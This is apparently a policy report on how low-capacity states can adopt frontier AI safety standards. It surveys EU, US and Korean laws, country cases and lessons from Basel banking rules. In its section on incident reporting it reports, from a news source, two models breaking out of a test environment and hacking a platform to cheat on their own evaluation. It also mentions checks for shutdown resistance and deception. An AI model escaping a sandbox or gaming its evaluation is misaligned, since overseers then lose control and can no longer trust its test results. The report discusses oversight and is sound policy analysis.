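# Adopting frontier AI safety standards in states with little regulatory capacity

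## What frontier AI safety standards require and what low regulatory capacity means

Frontier AI safety standards are the laws, codes and voluntary commitments under which companies test the most capable AI models, limit the dangers they find, and report serious incidents to governments. A few governments wrote nearly all of them, with heavy input from the companies. The models have spread much further than the rules. People almost anywhere can use a chatbot that runs on a model from California, while their own state may have no AI law and no official who has ever tested a model. Such a state can copy a standard quickly, but it is much harder to make a foreign developer, or a local hospital that uses its product, act differently as a result.

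### Models, evaluations and incidents

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several laws identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Korea set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. These thresholds become outdated quickly. In a statement printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's detailed rules for these models wrote that they had expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds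 of models might cross the threshold within a few years. Compute is also an indirect measure of capability, since better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same compute.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. One type is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Another is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do what its developer forbids. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a dangerous task. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these methods in its account of the EU rules. It also describes the four dangers that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation;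 and loss of control over the model.

Evaluation results may not hold outside the test conditions, because the software around a model, its safety filters and the computing power it may use for an answer all affect what it does. If a tester fails to draw out an ability, the model may still have it. In some countries, an *AI safety institute*, a public body that tests AI models, does part of the evaluation, but most such institutes can only advise developers.

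Incident reporting exists because testing misses some failures. A *serious incident* is an event in which an AI system contributes to grave harm, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious violation of rights. Laws set different thresholds. The US state laws cover catastrophes, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a failure that killed thirty people could fall below them. The EU also counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. Good reports let authorities warn others and developers fix the fault. They depend on records kept beforehand, and EU drafters noted that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company learns of the harm.

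Even a strong regulator can struggle to learn of serious incidents, as a case from July 2026 shows. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learnt of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU's requirement that companies report serious incidents had by then applied for almost a year, though Brussels could not yet enforce it.

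### What the main instruments require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts on frontier AI and finds four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework (a document that sets out the risks, the precautions and who is responsible), publish at least part of it, assess the risks of each model, and reduce the risks they find. The texts differ on outside testing. Some require it, others only encourage it, and several legislatures put it into a bill and later removed it.

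The EU AI Act of 2024 goes furthest. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model against theft and attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail. It is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, run a full assessment before release, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. CSET points out that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves and must publish summaries only in limited cases. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google,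 Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta said it would not sign.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, demand access to a model, require precautions, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request a model's withdrawal from the market (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

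California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and works mainly through publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. They must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but need not use any. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS sees a pattern since then in which strict bills fail and bills close to existing company practice pass. SB 53 is useful to distant states because anyone with an internet connection can read what companies publish under it.

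New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the same plan but has a shorter reporting deadline and no whistleblower protections. Its first version required outside evaluation, but the legislature dropped that clause after the companies opposed it. Illinois kept a similar clause in its law, SB 315. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the New York duties begin on 1 January 2027 and have a threshold of 500 million dollars in annual revenue.

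Korea's framework act on AI took effect in January 2026. Companies whose systems exceed the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a scheme for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act also requires foreign companies above a set size to appoint a representative inside Korea who answers to the ministry, a provision the American laws don't need. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

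Voluntary texts are less demanding than laws but apply more widely. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, twenty companies promised frameworks of the kind that later laws require. The newest text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), came out of a meeting that the French president hosted on 9 November 2026. Its signatories undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a public repository and share information on serious incidents. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to keep the means of shutting down models under their control. The text sets no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed,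 and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states and leaves the text open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine. One of the additions is Sierra Leone, a low-income country with no frontier developer. Such states rarely join frontier safety texts. Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, has also called for a greater African voice in AI governance, according to the Office of the President of Sierra Leone's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*.

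### The parts of regulatory capacity

*Regulatory capacity* is what a state needs to make rules and have people follow them. For frontier AI it has five parts: skilled staff, money, access to models, legal power and market weight. A *low-capacity state* is short of most of these and hosts no frontier developer. Scholars also use wider definitions. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, count data centres, research output, private investment and skills alongside laws and institutions. Their measure is useful for studying who shapes global rules, but it mixes the ability to build AI with the ability to supervise it. A state can have few chips and no patents and still run a competent regulator.

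Skilled staff are scarce even in rich places. Stan put the EU unit with the new powers at 36 people. The chairs of the EU drafting group had asked for 100 in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Their model was the UK's AI Security Institute, which used head-hunters, made trips to California and paid well above the usual government scale. National authorities within the EU are further behind. 高 reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point, which the Act required by August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) concedes that enforcement will depend partly on whether member states fund their national authorities properly.

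A regulator needs money for staff, computing time for tests, and lawyers for disputes. A government that must rent computing power abroad also needs foreign currency to pay for testing. Data centres are scarce in Africa, where Cai and Guan count about 260, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but a serious evaluation may need access to the model before release or with its safety filters off. The AI Office can demand such access by law. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets it by agreement with five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A low-capacity state has neither the legal power nor the agreements, and another government can cut off the access it does have. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked people without US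 citizenship from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

Legal power requires a statute that creates the duty, a court or agency that can enforce it, and somebody within reach to receive the order. Korea's domestic representative fills that last role. Market weight is the revenue a developer would lose by leaving, and it explains why a company responds to EU regulators. If a small, poor country carried out a threat to block a model, the developer might not notice the lost revenue, but the country's own users would certainly notice losing access.

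| Instrument | What the authority has to do | Capacity it draws on most |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Read confidential model reports, test models, order changes, impose fines | All five parts, above all skilled staff and market weight |
| California's SB 53 | Read public frameworks, receive incident reports, sue over breaches | Legal power over companies based in the state; some skilled staff |
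| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, for developers based mostly elsewhere | Legal power, with market weight behind it |
| Korea's framework act | Receive risk and incident documents, deal with foreign companies through their representatives | Legal power, and enough market weight that companies appoint a representative |
| Paris Call | Nothing that anyone can enforce | Almost none to sign; skilled staff to use what others publish |

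California's frontier AI law has much of its force because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The law looks light enough for any country to copy, but in a country where none of these companies has an office, the same text would have no particular company to bind.

### Why a state without a developer has a stake

People in low-capacity states use these models for schoolwork, medical questions and business, and they are harmed when the answers are wrong or the safeguards fail. They can also be harmed without using the models. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a third country's power grid, and repairs take longer where there are few engineers.

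EU rules may give states outside the EU safer models, but those states may not be told when a model fails on their territory. CSET argues that training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction, so precautions the EU requires will reach everybody. A model trained to refuse help with nerve agents, for example, will refuse in Freetown as well as in Frankfurt. But Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", which the law defines by their impact on the EU market. A danger peculiar to a country outside the EU, such as a model that gives bad medical advice in a language few Europeans speak, has no natural place in that assessment. Developers report incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities within the EU, under confidentiality rules. Nothing in the article obliges them to tell any other government.

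### Lessons from banking and medicines

There is little direct evidence on how low-capacity states fare with frontier AI standards because the standards are so new, but there are decades of evidence on how these states fare with bank and medicines regulation.

The *Basel standards* are international rules on how much capital banks must hold and how authorities should supervise them. A committee of mostly rich states negotiated successive versions (Basel I in 1988, then Basel II and III), and many states with no seat on the committee copied them. Some of the copying was *mock compliance*, in which a state formally adopts a standard but behaviour does not change.

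Medicines regulators in small countries cannot repeat the clinical trials behind every new drug. Many practise *reliance*, which means they give significant weight to another regulator's assessment but remain responsible for their own decision. The other regulator is called the *reference authority*. *Recognition* goes further, since the regulator accepts the reference authority's decision as sufficient. The AI counterpart of a reference authority would be a *reference evaluator*, a body whose model evaluations other states rely on.

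*Pharmacovigilance* is the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines after they go on sale. Governments built it up after the thalidomide disaster around 1960, when a sedative prescribed to pregnant women caused severe birth defects. Small countries take part by sending their reports to the World Health Organization programme's shared database in Sweden.

| Field | Where it resembles frontier AI | Where it does not |
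|---|---|---|
| Basel standards | A few rich states write the rules and many others copy them; the companies know more than their supervisors | Banks need a local licence, which the supervisor can withdraw; AI developers often have no local presence |
| Medicines reliance | The maker is abroad, and the tests cost more than a small regulator can afford to repeat | A medicine stays the same after approval; a developer updates its model, sometimes within weeks |
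| Pharmacovigilance | Rare harms appear only in wide use, and one country's few reports mean little until someone pools them | A doctor usually knows which drug the patient took; a victim may not know that a model was involved, let alone which version |

The difference in the medicines row is probably the most troublesome. A regulator that approves a tablet based on a foreign assessment can expect the same tablet next year. An evaluation of an AI model covers one version in one configuration, and the developer may have replaced both by the time a ministry reads it.

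### The example state

The example state is an invented country with round figures. It has 30 million people, of whom 3 million regularly use AI products. A data protection authority with 25 staff enforces its privacy law, and a computer emergency response team of 10 handles cyberattacks. The government can spend 1 million US dollars a year on AI oversight, or about 33 cents per regular user. The two bodies together have 35 people, one fewer than the EU unit that supervises frontier models, and all 35 already have other work. No frontier developer has an office in the country, and its parliament has passed no AI law.

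## Taking stock of the laws and institutions a state already has

A state without an AI law still has laws that apply to the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI, and officials who enforce them. Before drafting new rules, its government can list which public bodies have authority over whom, and which of them could add questions about AI to those they already ask. Most countries that have tried to govern AI without a frontier developer of their own have ended up relying on such bodies.

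### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The fullest evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, from France and Japan to Peru, Nigeria and Kenya. None of them hosts a frontier developer. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but outside estimates put both companies' models below the training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's law.

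Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept a text if it defined general-purpose AI (a wider class than frontier models) or a sub-class such as generative AI, or if it contained rules on a danger specific to such models. They left out defence and national security, court judgments and most voluntary company commitments. They divided each text into provisions, normally one per section. For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty, whether the wording is "must" or "should", and whether the text is binding law, guidance, a strategy or an unpassed bill. They put each provision under one or more of four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A language model helped with 471 of the 587 records, and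 a researcher checked each one against the original text.

The researchers also recorded missing rules. They entered a "confirmed absence" only if they had checked every type of source for that country and an outside expert who reviewed the findings knew of nothing further. If the search was incomplete, they entered "coverage uncertain". Most trackers of AI policy don't make this distinction, so a country that has no rule looks the same as a country that nobody has checked.

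The result was 101 legal and policy texts containing 382 provisions, plus 205 confirmed absences. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision under each of the four headings, but only five have more than one under each.

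The duties are also weak in other ways. Forty-six percent of the risk-assessment provisions place the duty on a public authority instead of a company, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the finished assessment to a named authority. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern what people do with a system and only 24 concern what the system can do. More than half of the prohibitions do not identify anyone who would notice a breach, and half of the jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious incidents.

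### Who tests models, and who can act on the results

Guidance often covers evaluation, but binding law rarely does. Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen jurisdictions, of which six are binding. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of those four, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's framework act, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract counts only the EU provision, so the Korean one is best treated as borderline.

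Companies and agencies mostly check themselves. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow or require an independent third party. Where independent checks exist, they usually come from an older field of regulation. For example, the data protection commissioner in Dubai's financial free zone already had the power to accredit certification bodies, and used it to set up certification for AI systems. The texts name sixteen kinds of check, from red teaming to audits, though uplift studies appear only twice. Most of the texts set no threshold or failure condition for these checks.

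Governments outside the EU have taken three other routes. The UK, Japan and Canada have set up public bodies to do the testing, and companies take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish test methods and let companies decide whether to use them. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on the authority of bodies that already existed. The state of New South Wales, for instance, requires its own agencies to follow an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception. A government circular imposes this requirement, so the state's parliament did not have to pass a law.

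Eleven jurisdictions now have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best known of the others, has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot order changes to them. A poor state that copies this design would spend scarce money on specialists whose findings nobody has to follow. It would do better to first make sure that an existing regulator can act on an evaluation, whoever carried it out.

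Such regulators are common. The study lists 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and nearly four in five of them existed before they took on that role. They are mostly ministries (53) and sectoral regulators (33), with 15 data protection authorities. Only 31 were created for AI, and four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner so far only proposed in a bill. Across all 144 bodies, 48 percent have such powers, so the older ones are much more likely to have them.

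Schwab and colleagues based these findings on texts and did not observe whether companies obey the rules or whether authorities use their powers. They also recorded each body's powers without checking whether it has the staff or money to use them. A country with a high count of provisions has written many sections on the subject, but those sections may not be strict. The headings come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best on them.

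The sample also represents low-capacity states poorly. The researchers chose jurisdictions with some weight in the AI economy or in international negotiations, and they warn against generalising from them. Kenya scored lowest on their scale of national weight, at 3.42 out of 10, yet it has a working data protection authority, a large technology sector and a seat in the international network of AI testing bodies. The sample includes no low-income countries. If half of these twenty jurisdictions have no binding rule, the share without one is probably higher among poorer states.

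The study also leaves out ordinary privacy, banking and consumer laws unless their text deals specifically with general-purpose AI. These are the laws that matter most to a state taking stock. A country can therefore have a blank row in the results and still have several regulators who could soon start asking about AI.

### Kenya

Kenya has one of the most ambitious draft AI laws. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises a bill sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu that had its first reading in April 2026. It would create an AI commissioner with the power to inspect premises, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The commissioner would sort AI systems into four risk classes, much as the EU does. Anyone supplying or using a high-risk system would have to assess its risks before deploying it. The maximum penalty would be a fine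 of five million shillings (roughly 40,000 dollars), two years in prison, or both.

The bill fits frontier models badly. It defines high-risk systems by the sector they are used in, such as health, farming or finance. A general chatbot has no fixed sector, so the commissioner would have to decide whether and how to classify it. The digest also gives the new office sixteen functions, from auditing systems to running literacy programmes across the country, and lists one of them, keeping a public register of high-risk systems, twice. The office's money would come from the National Assembly, donations and its own income. The Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, warned in a report summarised by iAfrica (2026) that the bill's credibility depends entirely on whether the commissioner has proper funding from the first day.

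The bill has since stalled. In October the Senate's technology committee rejected it, fearing that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would push local developers out of a young market (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The objection is serious because a 40,000-dollar fine could close a Nairobi start-up that adapts open-source tools for farmers, while a frontier developer would hardly notice it. On 4 December Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended the Senate not proceed until the country has a national AI policy. Kenya already had a national AI strategy and a draft policy by August, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026).

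For now, Kenyans must rely mainly on the Data Protection Act of 2019, which has its own commissioner and gives some protection against automated decisions. The next rules may come through cybersecurity policy. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* that a government technical committee had proposed a national defence against AI-assisted attacks.

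### Nigeria

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes four Nigerian AI bills that the House of Representatives combined and passed at second reading in December 2024. One would require developers to assess risks but, unlike the EU's law, has no scale for ranking those risks. Schwab and colleagues counted a later draft, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of 2025. It would put evaluation duties on AI providers, have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and require the minister to publish a yearly report on compliance. It contains no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents. In early July 2026, THISDAY reported that the act was weeks away (*National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, 2026), but Schwab and colleagues still counted it as an unpassed bill at the end of that month.

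Nigeria does enforce its privacy law. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, mention a major commercial bank that was fined hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 for breaking it. They also questioned Nigerian lawyers, who had little confidence in the country's institutions. Those answers are weak evidence, since they came from 27 volunteers in a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers, who filled in an online form, and seven more lawyers in a focus group. The fine is better evidence of what a Nigerian regulator can do to a large company that uses automated systems.

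### Brazil

Brazil's general AI bill has been before Congress since May 2023. Meanwhile, bodies with authority over particular fields have made their own rules. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, adopted rules for the AI that judges and clerks use, including impact assessments and audits. The electoral court has issued binding rules for those who distribute synthetic campaign material. All 18 of Brazil's binding provisions on AI come from these two sets of rules and the criminal law.

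These rules apply to courts, campaigners and criminals, groups that the issuing bodies already governed, and not to the company that built the model. Still, Brazil is the clearest case in the sample of a country that got binding AI rules without waiting for an AI law. The council and the electoral court needed no new institutions or powers, and each wrote rules for a field it knew well.

### Chile

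Chile's May 2024 bill would place evaluation duties on both providers and users of AI. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to stall in its present form. One described the government's revised text as a close copy of the EU AI Act and recalled that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

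Chile has no binding rule aimed at general-purpose AI, but its national consumer agency seems to have changed what companies do by recommending that they be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The evidence is one interviewee's account, so it is uncertain how much of the change the agency caused.

### South Africa

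South Africa is the only jurisdiction in the study with nothing under any heading. The government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, after people found AI-generated academic and legal references in the text. But the country has a privacy statute, the Protection of Personal Information Act, and an Information Regulator that enforces it. Although South Africa has no policy on general-purpose AI, the regulator can investigate a bank or hospital over how it uses personal data in an AI system. The blank row in the study is accurate, but it makes the country look less equipped than it is.

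### States outside the sample

Kazakhstan and Vietnam, neither of which is among the world's poorest countries, have gone further than Kenya, Nigeria or Chile by passing general AI laws. Kazakhstan passed its law in November 2025 and Vietnam in December 2025. Both laws took effect in early 2026, too recently to say much about enforcement.

In poorer states, AI strategies are much more common than AI laws. Ghana and Zimbabwe both launched national AI strategies in 2026. Zimbabwe's strategy proposes several new bodies, none of which had begun to operate by May, according to iAfrica. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy does not bind its members.

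Around 45 African countries have passed privacy laws, and 39 have a working data protection authority, up from fewer than ten in 2015. In many poor states, this authority is the most obvious body to start asking questions about AI. It has staff who can read a technical document, it already writes to companies, and the law it enforces covers personal data, one of the main inputs to AI products. It cannot do much about a model that helps somebody build a weapon, because that may not involve personal data.

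### Why banks follow guidance that is not law

Regulators can sometimes impose a duty in practice without a statute that mentions AI. Schwab and colleagues found the clearest examples in finance, where supervisors or their advisers in five jurisdictions have issued AI guidance. Although none of the five documents is a law, the researchers classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable.

A central bank's guidance carries weight because the central bank licenses and regularly inspects the banks it writes to, and can put pressure on them or even withdraw their licences. A ministry that publishes advice for the general public has no such power over its readers. Bank inspectors can ask about the AI guidance on their next visit, under powers that parliament granted for other reasons. In February 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a note that calls for qualified external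 experts to review the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. An expert who reviewed the study's findings on the Emirates considered the note equivalent to law in practice, because an institution that ignored it would risk its licence. India's document on AI in finance, by contrast, is an advisory committee's report rather than an instruction from the supervisor, and none of its provisions counted as enforceable.

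The figure of 15 enforceable provisions depends on the researchers' decision to class a "should" as enforceable whenever the body that issued it had enforcement powers. They did not observe a supervisor punishing a bank for ignoring AI guidance, and the claim that banks obey comes from experts in a handful of countries. The claim is plausible because banks obey supervisors on other matters, but it depends on the supervisor's standing. If a country's banks already treat its capital rules as paperwork, they will treat AI guidance the same way.

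Government purchasing works similarly. Japan's guideline for buying generative AI requires verification before a system goes live and again after a major model update, which helps because evaluations soon go out of date. It applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, so they have a reason to comply. A Japanese interviewee said that companies there read ministry guidance as meaning "obey". Governments elsewhere may not be able to count on that, but any government can refuse to buy a product.

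Neither route reaches the developer. A central bank can ask a bank what evidence it has that an AI product is safe, and the bank can pass the question to its supplier. A large bank may get an answer, but a small one will probably get a link to a public web page. Only four provisions in the study's sector-specific texts deal with evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none is enforceable. Existing duties apply only to the events the older law covers. A rule on suspicious payments, for example, applies only when there is a suspicious payment, whatever else the model has done. A supervisor can also withdraw guidance as easily as it issued it, so a new governor may reverse it.

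### The inventory for the example state

The example state has a data protection authority and a computer emergency response team. Like almost every state, it also has a central bank that licenses banks, a health ministry that licenses hospitals, and a finance ministry that sets the rules for public purchasing. Its inventory would look roughly like this.

| Existing body | Whom it has power over | AI duty it could start without a new law | What it would miss |
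|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Licensed banks | A letter telling banks to list the AI systems they use, name a responsible manager and keep evidence of testing | Unlicensed lenders; the developers themselves |
| Finance ministry | Ministries and companies that sell to them | A purchasing rule that requires test evidence before a contract and a new check after each major model update | Anything the state doesn't buy |
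| Data protection authority | Organisations that handle personal data | Questions about AI in its inspections, and a request for a risk assessment where the privacy law allows one | Harms that involve no personal data |
| Health ministry | Licensed hospitals and clinics | A licence condition that a clinician must review any diagnosis an AI system suggests | Patients who ask a chatbot at home |
| Emergency response team | Usually nobody; it advises and receives reports | A question about AI on its incident form, and public warnings about AI-assisted attacks | Organisations that choose not to report |

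The finance ministry should probably go first. It doesn't need to persuade or inspect a private company, and the rule is easy to write. It also gives officials practice in reading test evidence while only a single contract is at stake. The central bank's letter could follow within months, because there are few banks and it already knows them. The health ministry's condition is harder to enforce, since there are many hospitals and inspectors may not be able to tell whether a clinician really reviewed a diagnosis.

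The data protection authority has the widest reach but the least time. It has 25 staff, one for every 120,000 people who regularly use AI, so it has to work through the organisations that hold users' data rather than deal with users one by one. Even if the 35 officials at the authority and the response team each spent only one day a month on AI, that would take 420 working days a year, about the time of two full-time staff, away from privacy complaints and cyberattacks.

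Other duties need an act of parliament. No existing body in the example state can order a foreign developer to evaluate a model, hand over the results, report a failure or appoint a local representative. A bank may have some of these rights under its contract, but the state cannot enforce them for anyone else.

That leaves the people who use a chatbot directly rather than through a bank, hospital or ministry, and they may well be most of the 3 million. The privacy law may help them a little. Many such laws follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and apply to foreign companies that handle residents' data. If the example state's law does too, the data protection authority can at least write to the developer and demand an answer about personal data. It would have no similar power if the model gave a user dangerous medical advice.

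## Deciding which standards to adopt, adapt or leave out

A government that knows which of its bodies can act still has to decide what those bodies should require. The EU, Californian and Korean rules each contain several duties, and a state can adopt one without the others. Bank regulators in poorer countries have faced the same choice with the Basel standards for about thirty years. Researchers have tallied which parts those regulators adopted, studied their reasons, and worked out what the rules cost them.

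### The parts of the Basel standards

A bank lends mostly other people's money. When borrowers default, the loss falls first on the bank's capital, which is roughly what shareholders paid in plus the profits the bank kept. Basel I (1988) required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's *risk-weighted assets*, which the bank calculated by multiplying each loan by a weight for its riskiness and adding up the results. A $100 loan with a weight of 100 percent needed $8 of capital, and one with a weight of 20 percent needed $1.60. Basel I had only a few weights, so a bank could make riskier loans with the same weight without holding more capital.

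Basel II (2004) was meant to match banks' capital more closely to their risks. It has three "pillars". Pillar 1 sets capital requirements for the risks that borrowers default, that market prices move against the bank, and that the bank's own staff or systems fail. For each risk there are simple methods, in which supervisors or credit rating agencies supply the main figures, and advanced ones, in which the bank estimates the risk with its own models and the supervisor checks them. Pillar 2 covers the supervisor's work, including the power to demand more capital. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks so that investors can judge them.

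Basel III, written after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the amount and quality of capital banks must hold. It also added a *leverage ratio*, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of unweighted assets. Banks must hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and supervisors can demand extra capital when lending grows too fast. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600.

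The Basel Committee designed the pillars of Basel II to support one another, but regulators outside the committee don't have to adopt any of them, and no peers review their rules. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) therefore counts the components each country had adopted, out of ten in Basel II and eight in Basel III. The data come from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the committee in 2015.

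| Part of the standard | What the supervisor has to do | Adopters among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II, default risk | Set the weights and decide which rating agencies count | 59 |
| Basel II, failures of staff and systems | In the simple version, apply a formula to the bank's income | 57 |
| Basel II, market prices | Check the bank's trading positions | 38 |
| Basel II, the bank's own models for any of these | Test the models and withdraw permission if they are bad | 19 |
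| Basel III, new definition of capital | Decide which shares and debts still count as capital | 34 |
| Basel III, permanent capital buffer | Limit dividends when a bank falls below a fixed line | 24 |
| Basel III, 30-day liquidity rule | Study where local banks could find cash in a panic | 21 |
| Basel III, extra capital in a lending boom | Recognise the boom before it ends | 16 |
| Basel III, leverage ratio | Divide capital by total assets | 13 |

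### Wide but shallow adoption

*Room to Manoeuvre* (Jones, Beck and Knaack, 2018) reports that the average jurisdiction in its survey of 100 had adopted 3.5 of the ten components of Basel II and 1.3 of the eight in Basel III. Ninety had adopted at least part of Basel II or were doing so, but 19 of these had only drafted rules. Eighty-one had taken steps towards Basel III, but 40 of these had only started. In total, 29 jurisdictions had adopted no part of Basel II and 59 had adopted no part of Basel III.

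Poorer states adopted even less. The 100 include rich places such as Norway and Taiwan. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, from the same Oxford group, looks separately at 45 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Nineteen of them had adopted none of the 22 possible components and had stayed with Basel I or something like it. Only five had adopted ten or more.

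The numbers probably overstate adoption, since the survey was voluntary and regulators with something to report had more reason to answer. Jones and Zeitz counted a component as adopted once a final rule existed, and drew no conclusions about whether banks obeyed it.

They also looked for what set high adopters apart, using 115 countries for Basel II in 2008 and 100 for Basel III in 2015. Data on poorer countries had too many gaps for one large model, so they ran small regressions that each tested one explanation. The most reliable predictor was the depth of the financial sector, measured as credit to private borrowers relative to GDP. A country whose financial sector was one standard deviation deeper than another's had adopted about two more components of Basel II. Countries with a bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more than those without. The amount of capital banks already held made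 no difference, so the cost of raising more was probably not what held regulators back.

The paper's main explanation is complexity, which fits the data well but not perfectly. Only 19 jurisdictions allowed banks to use their own models, the hardest part to supervise, and that number had not grown since 2010. All but two of the 19, Bahrain and Peru, had also adopted Pillar 2, so most of these regulators strengthened supervision before they trusted banks to measure their own risk. But fewer countries had adopted the leverage ratio, which takes a single division, than the boom-time buffer, which needs a forecast. This may be partly because the committee introduced the leverage ratio only in 2013. Supervisors in emerging economies named a shortage of skilled people as their main obstacle, yet the number of supervisors per bank did not predict adoption. The staffing data are poor (China reported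 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand seven), so I would trust the supervisors' answers over the regression.

### Why regulators took rules that fitted badly

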